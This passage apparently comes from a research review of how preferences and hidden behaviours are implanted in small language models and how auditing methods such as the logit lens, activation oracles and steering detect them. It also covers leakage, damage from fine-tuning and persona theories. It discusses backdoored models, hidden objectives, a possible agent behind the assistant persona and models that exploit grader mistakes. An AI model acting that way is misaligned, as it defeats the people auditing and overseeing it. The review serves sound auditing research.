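The Italian preference is harder to interpret. In the second-to-last layer, mixed DPO pairs score 17 times as high as unmixed ones, and demonstrations and documents produce almost no signal. In the middle layer, integrated DPO scores highest, but the sixtyfold range in that column may be meaningless. To estimate how high a score could be by chance, the researchers had the judge for each behaviour score models trained on the other two. They report that every middle-layer score for Italian food was at or below that level.

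No single training method consistently made the preference easiest to detect. Unmixed demonstrations gave by far the highest score for submarines and one of the lowest for Italian food. Integrated DPO was the most consistent. The oracle and steering had their lowest or nearly lowest scores on it in every family, although the logit lens did comparatively well on its Italian version. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. It made the behaviour harder to find with the oracle in four comparisons and easier in two.

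The oracle's success also varied widely across the Italian versions when it read the difference between the trained model's activations and the earlier copy's, but it did about equally well on all of them when it read the trained model's activations alone. The logit lens depends even more on the earlier copy. Without it, the highest submarine score in the table falls from 68.7% to about 0.001%. Outsiders testing a commercial model rarely have a copy from just before it acquired the preference they are looking for.

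Preferences were consistently harder to elicit from submarine models trained on newly generated conversations than from those trained on adapted versions of existing ones. The oracle ranked the Italian versions quite differently on Gemma than on OLMo, though steering ranked them similarly on both. The order of the training data made little difference in the baking models, the only ones tested, but most of their scores were too low to vary much.

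### Passing the preference to a second model

Szablewski and colleagues also used every version as a teacher for distillation, training a fresh student model by SFT to reproduce the teacher's answers to a set of food questions. They paired Gemma teachers with OLMo students and vice versa to guard against subliminal learning, in which a student built on the same model as its teacher picks up the teacher's traits even from unrelated text.

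The researchers kept all of the teacher's answers, whether or not they favoured Italian food. A teacher with an expression rate of 12% supplies about seven ordinary answers for every Italian one, so the student has to learn a slight tilt from the overall pattern. With the learning rate and the stopping point chosen to match the teachers' rates, the students did learn it. They favoured Italian food in 7.6% to 15.6% of answers, compared with 9.2% to 14.7% for the trained teachers. (These figures leave out one student that wrote incoherent text.)

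The preference was generally much harder to read in the distilled students than in the models trained directly. This may be because a student also learns much else from its teacher, such as phrasing, formatting and usual answer length. These change the student's activations too, so the preference accounts for only a small part of the difference that the four methods examine. If so, the preference isn't necessarily weaker or better hidden in the students.

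The oracle did better on students whose teachers had been following a prompt. As in Maiya and colleagues' character training, those students never saw the prompt. Some of them also leaked their behaviour, and an investigator could sometimes guess it without access to their internals. The oracle's success may therefore have little to do with distillation.

Distillation removed most of the leakage that prompting had caused. Gemma, the prompted teacher, leaked in 6.4% of cases, while an OLMo student trained only on its food answers leaked in 0.4%. A student also trained on Gemma's answers to other questions leaked in 1.2%, presumably because some of those answers contained Italian food. These figures are low partly because the researchers accepted only students that leaked in under 1.5% of answers on a validation set. Even so, distilling a prompted model looks like a practical way to turn an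 instruction into a trained preference that mostly stays on its subject.

### Whether a score carries over

The logit lens processed the same conversations in the same way for every submarine version, so a twentyfold difference in scores means the versions differ internally despite behaving alike. We can't tell from the scores which part of that difference affects behaviour. The version trained on unmixed demonstrations had a strong trace of submarines in its activations during general conversation, but it mentioned submarines in only 0.4% of its answers to unrelated questions. Much of the trace may be a side effect of training on one subject. A method that relies on such a trace might find nothing in a model that acquired the same preference gradually.

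The versions may also behave differently in ways that the expression rate misses, a suspicion raised in a forum summary of the study's first version, also titled *The model organism lottery*. Suppose two models favour Italian food in 12% of their answers. One might suggest it occasionally in response to any food question, while the other suggests it every time someone asks about dinner and never otherwise. A forced choice between risotto and curry could give different results for the two models without either result being wrong. Training may also have done more general damage to some versions than to others. Wang and colleagues later found that the logit lens read the behaviour better in the OLMo models that had kept more of their original abilities.

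These results come from models of about one billion parameters with deliberately harmless behaviours. The researchers think such models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour such as deception, and a larger model might represent a preference more uniformly, however it learned it. They did not vary the expression rate within a family, so we can't tell from this study how much easier a method's task becomes as a preference gets stronger. They also tested only methods that read internal activity. Questionnaire answers could depend just as much on the training method, as they did with Atkinson and colleagues' models, but nobody has given the seven Italian versions a questionnaire.

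Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models built in many different ways, with matched expression rates, and averaging the scores rather than treating any single model's score as meaningful by itself. But if a method succeeded on every version with a separate implanting step and failed on integrated DPO, an average would obscure that failure. Someone looking for unintended preferences should give the integrated score more weight, because such preferences are likely to come from a small part of a large and varied training set. Even that score may be too optimistic, since integrated DPO alters only one late stage of training and the researchers expect a preference that enters earlier to be even harder to detect.

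## What implanting does to the rest of the model

Fine-tuning a model to recommend risotto also changes weights it uses for other tasks. Researchers seldom measure these side effects. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier projects that built models with a chosen behaviour. All eleven measured how often the behaviour appeared, but only four even partly reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation. This makes it harder to use such models to test an elicitation method. If a questionnaire fails to detect the implanted preference, the questions may be bad, or the model may no longer answer questions sensibly or have orderly preferences to find.

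### Less decisive models

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) provides evidence for the last possibility. It is an informal note on two to three weeks of work by Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group. The group tested models that other researchers had released, comparing each with the model it was built from. The tested models included Maiya and colleagues' characters, the AuditBench models and models with emergent misalignment, which misbehave broadly after training on narrowly harmful examples.

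To measure how coherent a model's preferences are, Arcadia Alignment borrowed the forced-choice method of Mazeika and colleagues, which shows each pair of outcomes in both orders. Under the Thurstonian model that they fit to the answers, the chance that a language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x - μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose x and y are one unit apart. If σ is 0.5 for both, the model picks x about 92% of the time, and if σ is 2 for both, about 64%. Decisiveness summarizes how far such choices are from a coin toss. Arcadia Alignment's version runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the most coherent.

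Among ordinary models, decisiveness rose with capability within each family. Nearly every implanted model was much less decisive than the model it came from, even when the original score was already low. The models with emergent misalignment came in several sizes, and decisiveness dropped at every size, though by less when the original score was lower.

A model's score can fall even if its preferences stay orderly. The 92% model and the 64% model in the example rank x and y the same way. If implanting only weakened the preferences, an elicitation method could still recover the ranking by asking more often, since a majority of about 25 independent answers at 64% is as reliable as one answer at 92%. Asking more often would not help if implanting scrambled the ranking. A new habit of answering "A" regardless of the options would also lower the score, because showing each pair in both orders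 turns that habit into an even split.

A high decisiveness score can also be misleading, because, as Mazeika and colleagues warn, a model might be decisive even if its preferences are arranged at random. They therefore also counted circular preferences and checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. Arcadia Alignment reports only decisiveness for the implanted models, so we can't tell whether implanting also changed how coherent their preferences are.

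Flattened preferences could also make an elicitation method look better than it is. A model that cares strongly about animals and is nearly indifferent to everything else will put animals at the top of any ranking. In an ordinary model, the same concern would be one of several strong preferences, alongside those about money, health and shutdown, and the method might miss it.

Implanting can also make a model more decisive. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama that were far more decisive about portfolios than the original, because the training set the strength of each preference as well as its direction. But they tested only portfolios, so the copies' preferences about other things may have weakened.

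### Which declines count as damage

Arcadia Alignment also ran some standard tests, and no model stayed close to its original on every one. Most of the models did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they became considerably worse at following instructions. Their perplexity on ordinary web text also rose, meaning they predicted it less well.

A commenter on the post thought the evidence of damage "quite weak", except for the decisiveness scores, which might reflect a real effect. The commenter argued that perplexity is a poor measure for models trained to chat, and that MMLU scores fell very little except in models such as the poetic, humorous and flattering ones, which nobody would expect to answer exam questions plainly. A model trained to be extremely good, in the commenter's view, will naturally refuse a little more often. The commenter expected most of the characters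 to follow precise instructions less well, and was surprised only that the Llama trained on goodness had become worse at this.

This is a fair objection to calling the models broken, since a poetic model that answers in verse is doing what its makers wanted. But an expected decline can be as much of a problem as an unexpected one when testing an elicitation method. Forced choice depends on the model answering with only "A" or "B", and a model that has become worse at following instructions may give unusable or careless answers whatever it prefers. This might even explain some of the drop in decisiveness. Comparing the model's choices when it writes freely with the probabilities it gives to the two letters would help check this.

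One failure has a more specific explanation. Qwen3-14B can reason in a marked section before it answers. The AuditBench version that defers to users used this section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. Sometimes it left out the markers or filled the section with stray words, such as the Chinese for "law enforcement". When Arcadia Alignment forced it to use the section, it still seemed able to reason.

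In a comment on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an AuditBench author explained that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new chat format with no reasoning markers, because it is harder to stop models that reason from revealing their secrets. The team had hardly used the Qwen models, and all its core results came from Llama. AuditBench's own conclusions therefore don't depend on the Qwen models, but other researchers, including Kane and colleagues, have relied on them. Another commenter had found that fully fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on answers with the reasoning left empty destroyed its ability to reason, while training with low-rank adapters sometimes left it odd and sometimes normal.

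### Training text that comes out unprompted

A different problem with the document-trained AuditBench models is that they repeat parts of their training articles about the fictitious PRISM-4 when nobody has asked about it. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one of them described how opaque AI systems like PRISM-4 are about their internal logic. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

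Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions without the system prompt that tells the model it is PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictitious laboratory behind it. The group examined 300 of the leaking completions and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs, because the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model itself. About half of the non sequiturs also stated the model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact.

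Multiplied together, these shares mean that about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour when nothing called for it. Someone who read 50 similar completions would have roughly an 80% chance of seeing at least one that did. An elicitation method based on a model's free writing could therefore succeed on these models without measuring any preference.

According to a comment by a member of a small independent team, the team found leaks of this kind in many public models beyond AuditBench, including models with backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). To expose the leaks, the team has the implanted model continue a large number of short openings, then compares its perplexity on each continuation with that of a trusted reference model. A continuation that the implanted model predicts well but the reference model predicts poorly is probably something the implanted model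 learned in training. When the team ranked the continuations by this difference, the top 10 or top 100 very often revealed the implanted behaviour, sometimes in the exact words of a training example.

In a forthcoming update, the team also gave the top-ranked passages to an AI auditor working on AuditBench. The commenter put the auditor's average detection rate at 0.73, higher than with any other tool tested so far, and close to perfect on the document-trained models. These figures come from a comment about an unfinished manuscript, so they need confirming. The team does not present the result as good news for auditing, because a model that became deceptive on its own would not have been trained on such articles and so could not leak them.

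Researchers can at least use the ranking to screen a new model before testing an elicitation method on it. If the top hundred passages include "this AI opposes regulation", the model is a poor test for any method that relies on the text it writes. It might still be usable for a method that relies only on choices, since a leaked article is not a choice between two options. The sceptical commenter similarly thought that the models as a whole are about as good at being assistants as before, but that their quirks are too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing.

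### A car buyer with a known rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The training data contained no articles, so none could leak. In one of the three scenarios, the model uses ten facts about a car, such as its year, price, colour and horsepower, to decide whether to buy it. The rule is a randomly drawn decision tree, a series of tests that leads to an answer. Each tree uses between one and four facts. A one-fact tree might accept every car from 2010 or earlier and reject the rest.

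Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases. They wrote the examples in about a thousand sentence patterns and tested the models on a new one, so a model could not succeed by memorizing the layout. Like the attribute weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, a random tree gives an answer key that a model can't guess from common sense. Unlike a utility function, the tree has no trade-offs, so a car from 2015 fails the one-fact rule above however cheap it is.

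Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models to make decisions by a rule. A third learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give confident false explanations based on facts the rule ignores, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no. GPT-5.1, acting as the investigator, tried to work out each model's rule from ten of its decisions, and a second language model applied that guess to 90 more cases. When models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations helped the investigator at least as much as any tool that reads internal activity. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

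The experiment separates what a tool finds inside the model from what the investigator could have learned by asking. Zhong and colleagues express the limit as

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the investigator already has from the model's earlier answers, its explanations and the new case itself. If the explanations already give the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.02 (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information), the best possible gain is 10 percentage points. The rule also had to be in the weights for this to work, because a tool could find a rule in the prompt just by reading it.

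The models that learned to answer only yes or no may have lost more than the ability to explain their answers. Wang and colleagues show one that wrote nothing when asked to continue after "because". A questionnaire would fail on this model even if it had perfect access to its rule, so such models may not be a clean test of what a preference elicitation method can do without a truthful self-report.

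### What retraining restored

Wang and colleagues hold that a good model organism should show its behaviour at the right times, keep the original model's abilities, and show no sign of having been altered in its output on unrelated subjects. They measure abilities with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies in ordinary conversations. They use two tests to check for signs of alteration.

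One test compares how the original and implanted models reason. Both solve the same maths problems, and a judge that has seen labelled examples from each tries to tell which model wrote a new solution. The score is 2(1 - d), capped at 1, where d is the fraction of solutions the judge identifies correctly, so the implanted model gets a perfect score if the judge does no better than chance. The other test takes the average difference between the two models' internal activity on web text, decodes it into words, and counts how many relate to the implanted behaviour.

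Wang and colleagues applied these tests to 80 of the car buyers that had learned only to say yes or no. Zhong and colleagues had trained these buyers by SFT, so Wang and colleagues trained a second version of each by DPO, with the same rule and the same 95% standard. The table gives averages over trees of all four sizes.

| Measure | Gemma before implanting | SFT car buyers | DPO car buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
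| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.6% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Chat quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| How often the judge identifies the reasoning | 50% | 77% | 55% |

Relative to the original model, chat quality was 85.7% after SFT and about 94% after DPO. The reasoning score was 46.7% after SFT and about 88% after DPO. The judge could recognize the SFT models' solutions about three times in four, so the 46.7% does not mean that they had lost half their ability to reason. Words about cars were rare in the internal activity of both the SFT and DPO models.

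Complicated rules did more harm to the rest of the model, and researchers who want a detailed target preference should expect this. After SFT, models kept 89.6% of their original chat quality with one-fact trees and 79.6% with four-fact trees. Complicated rules were also harder to implant with DPO. The default settings worked for all 20 one-fact trees but only seven of 20 four-fact trees, and the others needed more aggressive training.

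Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO's advantage holds for more realistic behaviour by giving Llama 3.1 8B three biases in medical exam questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the model than SFT for all three, mostly by keeping its medical knowledge. The reason is unclear. DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, but adding a similar penalty to SFT barely changed what the model kept.

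Standard DPO can also damage the model. The version that worked had an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Models trained to have the age bias chose aggressive treatment for young patients in 63% of cases on average with this term and 17% without it. Without the term, models trained with strong settings tended to repeat one word or stop after a few words, and those trained with weak settings barely learned the bias.

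Szablewski and colleagues tried adding ordinary chat data to hide traces of training. Here, adding it made the medical models' reasoning easier to recognize in all six comparisons. After DPO with one such dataset, bullet points appeared in 11.1% of the maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama, because the chat data was full of them. Models trained on the chat data alone changed in much the same way. Chat quality fell by more than a third in a few Pando models that Zhong and colleagues had trained with web text mixed in.

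Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data without a particular reason. But a tendency to use bullet points need not matter to someone studying preferences, as long as it doesn't change what the model chooses. None of their measures tests whether the model's choices have changed, so a model could pass them all and still have lost most of its native preferences. A researcher who needs those preferences intact should also measure them before and after implanting, as Arcadia Alignment did.

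### Whether damage hides the rule

Among the released car buyers, models that scored better on general knowledge and chat quality also had rules that investigators recovered more accurately, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.42. These correlations don't show that damage makes a rule harder to find, because the pattern was just as strong for an investigator that saw only ten of a model's decisions. Those decisions followed the rule exactly, so the model's conversational skills could not have affected them.

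Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to how complicated the rules actually were. Because they chose the answers at the ends of each tree at random, some trees that appear to test three facts depend on only one, such as whether the car is used. Such a rule is easier to guess, and training it into a model does less damage. Once they accounted for this, the correlations almost disappeared.

Comparing the SFT and DPO versions of the same car buyer avoids the problem because both follow the same rule. In this comparison, the link still held only for the logit lens. Changes in the four quality scores together explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, and it improved most on models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. The same changes explained 16% of the variation for circuit tracing, but that result depended on a single model. The other seven methods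 showed no dependable link.

The lens did better on the Lottery's more capable models, but DPO had produced most of those, and with 19 models we can't separate the effect of ability from that of the training method. In the medical models, the relationship between ability and the lens's results changed direction with the bias. Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to count words related to each bias. Among models with the race bias, the lens found more such words in those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), while among models with the gender bias, it found fewer in those that had kept more chat quality (-0.40).

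How often a model mentioned its bias while reasoning mattered more. The researchers had trained only the final answers, so the reasoning came from the original Llama's habits. Among the biased answers, the reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of cases for the race bias, sex in 44% for the gender bias and age in only 9% for the age bias. Across the 163 models, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the bias correlated at 0.79 with an auditor's success in ordinary conversation. An undamaged model may therefore be easy or hard to read. Damage is a reason to distrust a test result, but we can't assume that it lowered the result and correct for that.

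### Merging back toward the original

Damage and the implanted behaviour both come from the change in the weights, so a researcher can reduce the damage by undoing part of the change. Wang and colleagues do this by averaging:

W = (1 - q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the weights after implanting, and q for a number between 0 and 1. Setting q to 1 leaves the implanted model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the implanted preference. If the training used an adapter, W₁ is W₀ plus the adapter, and the formula reduces to W₀ plus q times the adapter. The researcher can then weaken the preference by scaling down the adapter, without further training.

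Merging helps if the damage fades faster than the behaviour, as seems to have happened in one model with the age bias. The model chose aggressive treatment for 72% of young patients before merging and about 75% at q = 0.9 and 0.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate fell below the researchers' 60% minimum only at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's, and the reasoning score rose from 0.91 to 1. Those gains cover the whole range of q, so a model that still meets the 60% minimum probably gets only part of them.

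The next table compares the training methods across all three biases. The quality score averages five measures, and a score of 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the original. The score covers only models that passed, meaning they showed the bias often enough for the target patients and rarely enough for everyone else.

| Bias | Quality, SFT | Quality, DPO | Quality, DPO merged | DPO models that passed | Merged models that passed |
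|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 | 8 of 36 | 13 of 135 |
| Race | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 14 of 18 | 24 of 90 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 12 of 18 | 21 of 90 |

Merging gave the highest quality for every bias, but it added only 0.003 to 0.012, while the switch from SFT to DPO had added at least 0.03. Merging also made most of the models fail. For the race bias, 78% of the DPO models passed before merging and 27% afterwards. Failures matter little when a researcher can try many values of q in an afternoon, but someone who picks a single value without checking is likely to end up with a model that no longer has the intended bias.

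These biases only had to clear a threshold. A target preference with an exact value is less forgiving, because averaging the weights brings back some of the native preference. Take Buchanan and Foster's nearly risk-neutral Llama, with a target b of 0.0001 and a scale of 1. The original had a b of 0.0091 and a scale of 0.039. Suppose that merging mixes the two models' logit gaps in the same proportions as their weights, which is only a rough assumption. At q = 0.8 the scale would be 0.2 × 0.039 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.81, and b would be

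(0.2 × 0.039 × 0.0091 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.0001)/0.81 ≈ 0.00019

The merged model would make nearly all the same choices, but its b would be almost twice the target of 0.0001. A method that returned the target would be wrong about the merged model, so the researcher has to estimate the learned preference again after merging and use that estimate as the ground truth.

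## Whether implanted choices amount to values

Most checks on an implanted preference compare a model's behavior with its makers' specification. A model could pass these checks without valuing what its makers specified. It may have learned a different preference that gives the same answers to the tested questions. Its preference may affect which option it picks but nothing else it does. Or it may be predicting what some character would pick. These possibilities matter when testing an elicitation method, because the method may be used to measure something the checks did not cover.

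### Preferences that predict the same choices

Suppose researchers want to give a model a taste for light, but every bright flat in their training data is also on a high floor. To keep the arithmetic simple, score light and height from 0 to 1 and let the two scores be equal for every flat. With weights w_L on light and w_H on height, a flat's utility is

U = w_L × light + w_H × height = (w_L + w_H) × light

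The training choices therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights. A model with all its weight on light makes the same training choices as a model with all its weight on height. The table gives the utilities for four models whose weights sum to 100, first for a training flat and then for two flats that break the link between light and height.

| Weight on light | Weight on height | Training flat (light 0.6, height 0.6) | Dim high flat (light 0.2, height 0.9) | Bright low flat (light 0.8, height 0.1) | Choice between the last two |
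|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 | Bright low |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 10 | Dim high |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 45 | Dim high |
| 150 | -50 | 60 | -15 | 115 | Bright low |

If the test flats have the same link between light and height, all four models get a perfect score. Estimating the learned weights doesn't distinguish them either, because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would give equal weights for all four, which is right for only one.

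Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same problem. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero for everything does so, because no behaviour can then earn more than any other. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives, but the single function this rule picks may not be the agent's own.

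More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They also gave a rule for when this matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R produces, and g(R) the answer someone wants from it. The data are good enough if

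f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In the example, f gives the model's choices among the tested flats. If an elicitation method only has to predict choices among similar flats, all four models give the same answer and the ambiguity is harmless. If the method has to find out whether the model likes light, the ambiguity is fatal.

It can also become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose an agent always chooses a box that is equally likely to contain cake or fruit over a sandwich worth 4 to it. Cake might be worth 10 and fruit 0, both might be worth 5, or fruit might be worth 10 and cake 0, since the box is worth 5 on average each way. If nine boxes in ten now contain cake, the box's average value becomes 9, 5 or 1, and the agent that likes only fruit switches to the sandwich. Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version. When the odds of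 an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward.

The best reply is to watch the agent in more than one environment. An observer who knew the box's value at both odds could solve two equations for the values of cake and fruit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that they must differ enough. If the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The 2021 and 2022 results assume that the noise in the agent's choices follows a known formula, which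 is a strong assumption about a language model.

The equivalent for flats is to vary light and height independently. Someone who chooses by light and someone who chooses by height would then disagree on about half of all pairs, so they would agree on 50 pairs in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. Held-out tests help for the same reason, but only if the held-out questions differ in kind from the training questions. Holding out a random tenth of the original flats would not help, because light and height would still be linked. Marks and colleagues ran a better test, using flaws that their reward-seeking model had never practised exploiting.

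Recording how often a model makes each choice also narrows the range of possible preferences. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, because the error rate shows how close two options are in value. This is a reason to train on the strength of each preference, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama, rather than only on which option wins.

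However, independent attributes let researchers distinguish only the rules they thought of. A model trained on Macbeth's purchases might be following a dislike of light, a guess about what Macbeth would buy, or a habit of giving whatever answer training rewarded. Researchers cannot distinguish these rules by using different pairs of flats, because all three give the same answer to every pair. They have to change something else, such as what the choice leads to or who is making it.

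### When the preferred outcome is a prize

Zhou and Ackerman first used forced choices to estimate preference rankings for seven chat models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The rankings covered four domains, which were which country's people to save, which religion's people to save, which animals to save, and which policies to adopt. By the usual standard, the models had clear preferences, because the 28 rankings predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

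Then the models entered writing competitions, in which they wrote essays, grant abstracts or reports on technical failures, or translated from Chinese. The models were told that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries under prompts that differed only in that outcome, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes. If a model worked harder for what it preferred, its entries for preferred outcomes should have won more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, not counting ties.

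The table compares the result with three other changes to the prompt.

| What the first entry had | What the second entry had | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as prize | Dispreferred outcome as prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
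| Harmful cause as prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better and the judges could notice. The preferred prize clearly improved it in none. Offering more strongly preferred outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Even the chance to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the size of the plea's.

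A defender of forced choice can reply that a preference doesn't have to work as an incentive. A conscientious translator may hope that one charity gets the money and still translate just as well for another. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The rankings might therefore guide decisions about outcomes without affecting how hard a model works for them.

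The models may also have had no reason to take the prize seriously. Vernon Smith required experimenters to give their subjects a real claim to the reward, and a sponsor in a prompt gives the model no such claim. Models did worse work when the prize was harmful, which suggests that they don't ignore such promises. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A trained reluctance to help with anything that mentions such a cause would lower the quality of the work in the same way, whether or not the model expected the sponsor to pay.

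The experiment tested only native preferences, so applying its result to implanted ones is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for preferences implanted through A-or-B answers, since that training changes which letter the model gives and has no direct connection to effort. It is less convincing for a hidden objective, which training builds into the model's behavior from the start.

Implanting would make the experiment better controlled, because researchers could train two copies of a model to rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. If one copy wrote better essays when the reward was saving pandas and the other when it was saving whales, the wording of the rewards could not explain the difference. If neither copy's essays changed with the reward, an elicitation method based on effort should find no preference in either, and that result should not count against the method.

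### The model's values or the character's

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, and to do this well it has to predict what the people in the text would say and do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a finished chatbot still works largely this way. Further training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose values are the ones users encounter. It makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as it does for a character in a novel, but it is much more doubtful whether the question makes sense for the network itself.

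On this view, a training example changes a model by providing evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, because someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappears, since the same answers show only that the character follows instructions.

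This predicts which implanted preferences should become the Assistant's. When a prompt has the model decide on Macbeth's behalf, the prompt explains why the model buys a dark flat, so the purchase is evidence about Macbeth and hardly any about the Assistant. Maiya and colleagues' character training gives the student model no such explanation for the answers it is trained on, so training on them should change the Assistant itself.

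One objection to treating implanted choices as values is that a model can drop a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant to a direction in the model's activations and finds the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the Assistant, and some ordinary conversations make it drift. A preference that disappears whenever the model moves away from the Assistant looks more like part of a role than something the model values.

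Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether we attribute values to the network or to its personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona partly by its consistent values, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona. By that definition, a model whose values change has switched to another persona, and the first persona's values have not changed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly treats the network as a simulator, not a mind, and attributes stable beliefs and values to personas.

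Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe two opposing accounts of what lies behind the persona. In one, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. AI researchers call this the "masked shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, with no goals beyond simulating the character accurately. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. The forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* says that improving the persona may be most of what safety requires if the operating-system account is right, but is not enough if the shoggoth account is. If the shoggoth account is right, preference elicitation could measure the Assistant's preferences perfectly and still miss those of the underlying agent.

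To separate the accounts, researchers could implant a preference in one persona and then switch personas. If preferences belong to personas, this one should disappear when another persona takes over and return when the first one does. If there is an agent behind the personas, it should leave traces in all of them, so that even personas with different values would depart from their roles in the same direction when they had strong reasons not to. Persistence across personas would not be enough to show such an agent, because fine-tuning changes weights that all the personas share and might give each of them the new preference. Researchers would therefore also need to run the same switches on the model before fine-tuning, for comparison.

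Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to the Assistant's choices in Gemma, then applied it to six other prompted personas. The "evil" persona's utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's, yet the probe's predictions for that persona correlated positively with its actual utilities, at 0.24. Under that persona, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones. Steering along the probe's direction raised the chance of picking a given task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six personas. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that marks an option as good, while differing in which options it marks.

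They also looked for a set of preferences that all the personas gravitated toward, and found no clear sign of one. This fits the operating-system account better, but the evidence is limited because a probe trained on choices between everyday tasks might easily miss an agent whose goals have nothing to do with those tasks.

Something other than the persona seems to influence what characters do. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed characters in simulated stories and compared their decisions with those the same model made by default, without the persona. At about 75% of 2,824 decision points per model, the default action already suited the character. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews and still made exactly the decisions the model made by default. When the persona called for unacceptable behavior, characters engaged in it 79% to 87% of the time with five of the models, but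 64% with GPT.

The simpler explanation for the remaining cases is that the Assistant's traits persist when the model plays another character, not that a separate agent lies behind the characters. Developers train the model to play the Assistant by default, and the Assistant has scruples that a villain in a story lacks. The 75% figure is one more reason to compare a prompted model's score with its score without the persona.

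The best reply to the persona objection is that an elicitation test can measure a character's preferences if researchers implant the preference in the character they intend to question. If they want to know about the Assistant, they should train and test without any other name in the prompt. The same reply applies to a model that exploits its grader's mistakes because it has read about AI systems that do so. If values belong to characters, and the character this model plays reliably does whatever it believes will raise its score, then that character values the score in the same sense that the Assistant values honesty. Researchers would still need to find out how much of the model's behavior comes from that character.

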